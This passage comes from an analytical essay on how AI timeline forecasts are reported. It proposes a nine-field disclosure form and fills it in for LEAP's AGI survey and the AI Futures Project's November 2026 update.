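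STREAM comes close to forecasting in its last group of questions, which cover whether a report predicts the model's near-term performance, whether it gives conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether the company registered those conditions in advance. The checklist doesn't specify what a good prediction has to contain. McCaslin and colleagues also make clear that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could document a poor test perfectly.

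Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

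The same label can also cover different tests. One claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the MATH benchmark refers to its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a version of the test reported by one particular source. Reuel and colleagues trace each score back to this level of detail. A forecaster who extrapolates "the MATH score" without doing so may be fitting one trend to results from two different tests. A forecast also can't state its measurement conditions if the results it relies on were reported without them.

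### Parts of a standard for forecasts

Forecasters who publish explicit rules have mostly written them for their own use. The State of AI Report, for example, requires a named event, a threshold and a deadline. But several proposals would apply more widely.

Survey designers have been advised since 2023 to tell respondents whether to assume that no catastrophe comes first, whether to assume that safety concerns won't slow progress, and whether the question is about when an AI will exist or when someone could build one. They should also say whether they want an independent impression, which is what a person would conclude from the evidence alone, or an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what other people think. A panel that mixes the two counts some opinions more than once, first from the people who hold them and again from those who defer to them.

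Beyond disclosure, Sarma and colleagues recommend in their RAND review that institutions test the most influential models as rigorously as others test climate models, intelligence forecasts and macroeconomic projections. These institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting. They would challenge each model's core assumptions, publish how sensitive its results are to them, and compare its predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. They could not do most of this for a forecast that consists of a date and an essay.

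The AI Futures Model is easier to test because its users can change the inputs. Its website also keeps dated copies of individual forecasts. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that Daniel Kokotajlo had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, they linked to his August 16 forecast and its settings. Few other forecasters make their past forecasts so easy to check.

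The website can't help with forecasts made without the model, though, and a reader who changes one of the model's inputs still gets an answer in the group's own milestones.

### A one-page form

The form below combines these proposals, and no organization has adopted it. It has nine fields, each of which takes a sentence or two to answer.

| Field | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Milestone and test | The event, the evidence that would settle whether it has happened, and who decides |
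| Availability and cost | Whether the AI has to be possible, built, on sale or in wide use, and the most it may cost to run |
| Compute path | Yearly growth, which budget is growing (one training run, a company's research, the world's chips), and when growth slows |
| Algorithmic rate and reference | Yearly gain, the measure of ability, and the older method that the gain is relative to |
| Measurement conditions | For any trend used: success rate, human reference, tools, limits on time and spending, and who marks the work |
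| World condition | What the forecast assumes about war, regulation and deliberate slowdowns, and the chance that the assumption holds |
| Statistic and aggregation | Dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, the chance of "never", and the method of combining people or model runs |
| Information date | The last day on which new evidence could have changed the answer |
| Most sensitive input | The input whose plausible range moves the median date most, and by how much |

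The fields for the milestone, world condition, statistic and date have counterparts in EPIFORGE. The measurement conditions field comes from STREAM, and the last field is a small version of the sensitivity analysis that RAND calls for. The fields for cost, compute and algorithms have no close equivalent in epidemiology, but are included because AI forecasts often differ on them.

A forecast should state which event it predicts, because someone who writes only "short timelines" could mean several different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz lists six possibilities, including an AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death.

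The world-condition field asks for a probability so that readers can estimate the unconditional date without making a political forecast of their own.

To fill in the last field, a forecaster can vary one input at a time across its plausible range and record how far the date moves. In Kokotajlo's three-input model of coding uplift, varying the uplift required for an Automated Coder moves the date by four months, varying the doubling time moves it by six, and varying present uplift across the range of estimates moves it by 20. The entry would read "present uplift, 20 months". Readers who disagreed with the forecast would know which input to check first, and researchers would know which one was most worth measuring.

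This method misses inputs that matter only in combination, such as compute growth and algorithmic progress that slow down together. A forecaster who believes two inputs are linked should change both at once and say so.

### Two forecasts on the same form

Here is the form filled in for LEAP's AGI question from spring 2026 and the AI Futures Project's November update. The entries come from the summary that opens each announcement and from each group's published definitions and settings. "Blank" means that these sources don't specify the term.

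| Field | LEAP experts | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone and test | Beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation; most panelists agree that it exists | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have it than the best human researchers without AI. TED-AI: matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Who decides: blank |
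| Availability and cost | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Built. TED-AI may use half of US AI computing power to do a tenth of US remote jobs |
| Compute path | Blank | The AI Futures Model's projected path; the simpler extrapolations state none |
| Algorithmic rate and reference | Blank | AI currently speeds up overall progress 1.7-fold, relative to the historical pace |
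| Measurement conditions | Human performance as of 2025. Tools, time limits and marking: blank | METR's assessment of one company, plus its employees' own reports |
| World condition | AGI arrives before 2100 (80%). War and regulation: blank | No substantial deliberate slowdown. Chance that this holds: blank |
| Statistic and aggregation | Panel medians: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" in 2027; TED-AI 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
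| Information date | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | November 10, 2026 |
| Most sensitive input | Blank | METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up |

LEAP mostly omits the causes behind its forecasts. Readers know fairly precisely which event the panel is forecasting, but they can't work out how the date would change if chip sales slowed. The AI Futures Project explains causes in some detail, but its readers may struggle to tell when the milestone has arrived. The milestone depends on whether a company would rather keep the AI than its researchers, and no company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out.

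Both groups could fill in some of their missing fields with little effort. The AI Futures Project could name a judge, as LEAP does. LEAP could ask its panelists how likely a deliberate slowdown is and what dates they would forecast without one. It may already have much of the information for the last field, because the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040.

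Even when a forecast gives a number, it may also need to explain how that number was calculated. The 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's column comes from METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of Anthropic's roughly twofold speedup was due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74, which matches the group's figure. On an ordinary scale, it would be 1.8. The difference is small here, but at an overall speedup of 3, the top of METR's range, the two methods give 2.4 and 2.6.

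Lifland and colleagues say that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Anyone who quotes the number without the words "overall progress" could badly understate what the group believes.

A forecast that names its most sensitive input should also state how many months that input moves the date. For example, one of the group's other methods extrapolates how much extra help AI gives researchers with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027 if employees' reports of past help are accurate, and in July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. The five-month difference depends on how much AI helped researchers in 2025, which nobody measured well.

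### Would a form help?

Many forecasters choose a year by weighing a range of impressions, without assuming a particular path for compute. If a form required them to supply growth rates, some would probably make up numbers, and readers would mistake those numbers for the reasons behind the date. The form therefore has to accept "not used" as an answer, which also tells readers that they can't adjust the date by changing an input. EPIFORGE similarly covers both purely statistical models and models of how a disease spreads, and asks authors to say which kind they used.

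People who can't list the inputs to their forecast can usually still answer a conditional question. A survey could ask for a median date, and then for the median if spending on chips stopped growing next year. The difference shows how much the respondent's forecast depends on growth in chip spending. The extra questions take time, however, and the busiest experts may not complete a long survey.

A shared baseline is riskier than a shared form. If AI forecasters had agreed in 2020 to use the rate of algorithmic progress in Ajeya Cotra's model, which was far below the rate Epoch AI later measured, they would all have made the same error. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Forecasters also influence one another without a shared baseline. For example, Kokotajlo chose his doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to two colleagues.

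Other fields have found ways to limit the problems a shared baseline causes. NLR shows published and harmonized estimates side by side, so the original disagreement stays visible. Climate researchers share several pathways instead of one. AI forecasters could first publish the date from their own inputs, then add a second date based on common inputs. Panels could collect independent estimates before showing anyone the group's answer. Some herding would probably remain, since forecasters whose numbers are far from the baseline will feel pressure to explain the difference, but readers need that explanation anyway.

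Definitions go out of date quickly in AI. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The AI Futures Project built its August update around the Automated Coder and its November update around the Superhuman AI Researcher, because events had made the later milestone seem urgent. A standard that fixed these definitions would leave forecasters predicting dates for milestones that no longer matter.

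Forecasters can add new questions and still keep asking an old one. LEAP's spring survey repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040 as measured on the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver's scale ranks technologies from 1 to 10, with credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The scale is vague, but the wording and the people stayed the same, so the rise must come from new information or second thoughts, which can't be said of the changes in most published AGI dates.

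When forecasters have to change a definition, it helps to include a short list of what changed. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project separately listed its switch to a new version of METR's test, the results of three newly tested models, and Kokotajlo's decision to lower the bar for an Automated Coder. Readers can see from this that only part of the shift in the forecast reflects progress in AI.

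Reuel and colleagues note that documentation requiring evaluators to complete new forms by hand has not been widely adopted. Companies' own reports are the least complete. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same test, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Forecasters may do better because they have less to hide, but they might still be tempted to paste the same text into a long form each time.

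Reuel and colleagues avoid the problem by filling in most of their cards automatically from public material and accepting cards with gaps. The same approach could work for forecasts. Whoever compiles a chart of AGI dates could use software to draft an entry for each forecaster, then ask the forecaster to correct it. Correcting a draft takes less effort than writing one, and forecasters have a good reason to reply if the entry under their name is wrong.

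Outsiders would still have to check the entries, since the Forecasting Research Institute would presumably have made the same mistake on a form as it did in describing LEAP's question about rapid progress. But they could check a field labeled "share of panelists expected to choose this scenario" or "probability of this scenario" against the questionnaire more easily than a sentence in a long announcement.

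Some forecasts depend on secret inputs, such as a company's plans for buying chips. STREAM proposes giving sensitive test details to an independent third party, which then publishes a statement about them. An AI company that forecasts its own progress could do the same with its compute projections.

Asking for nine fields might also discourage some people from making public predictions. In its essay on Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making predictions at all, but wished they were more precise and included intermediate steps. A chief executive who is asked about the future in an interview won't fill in all nine fields and shouldn't have to, but the first field alone would help a lot. If Amodei had said whose code he meant and how to count it, people could have checked whether AI wrote 90% of it by counting, instead of arguing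 about it for a year.
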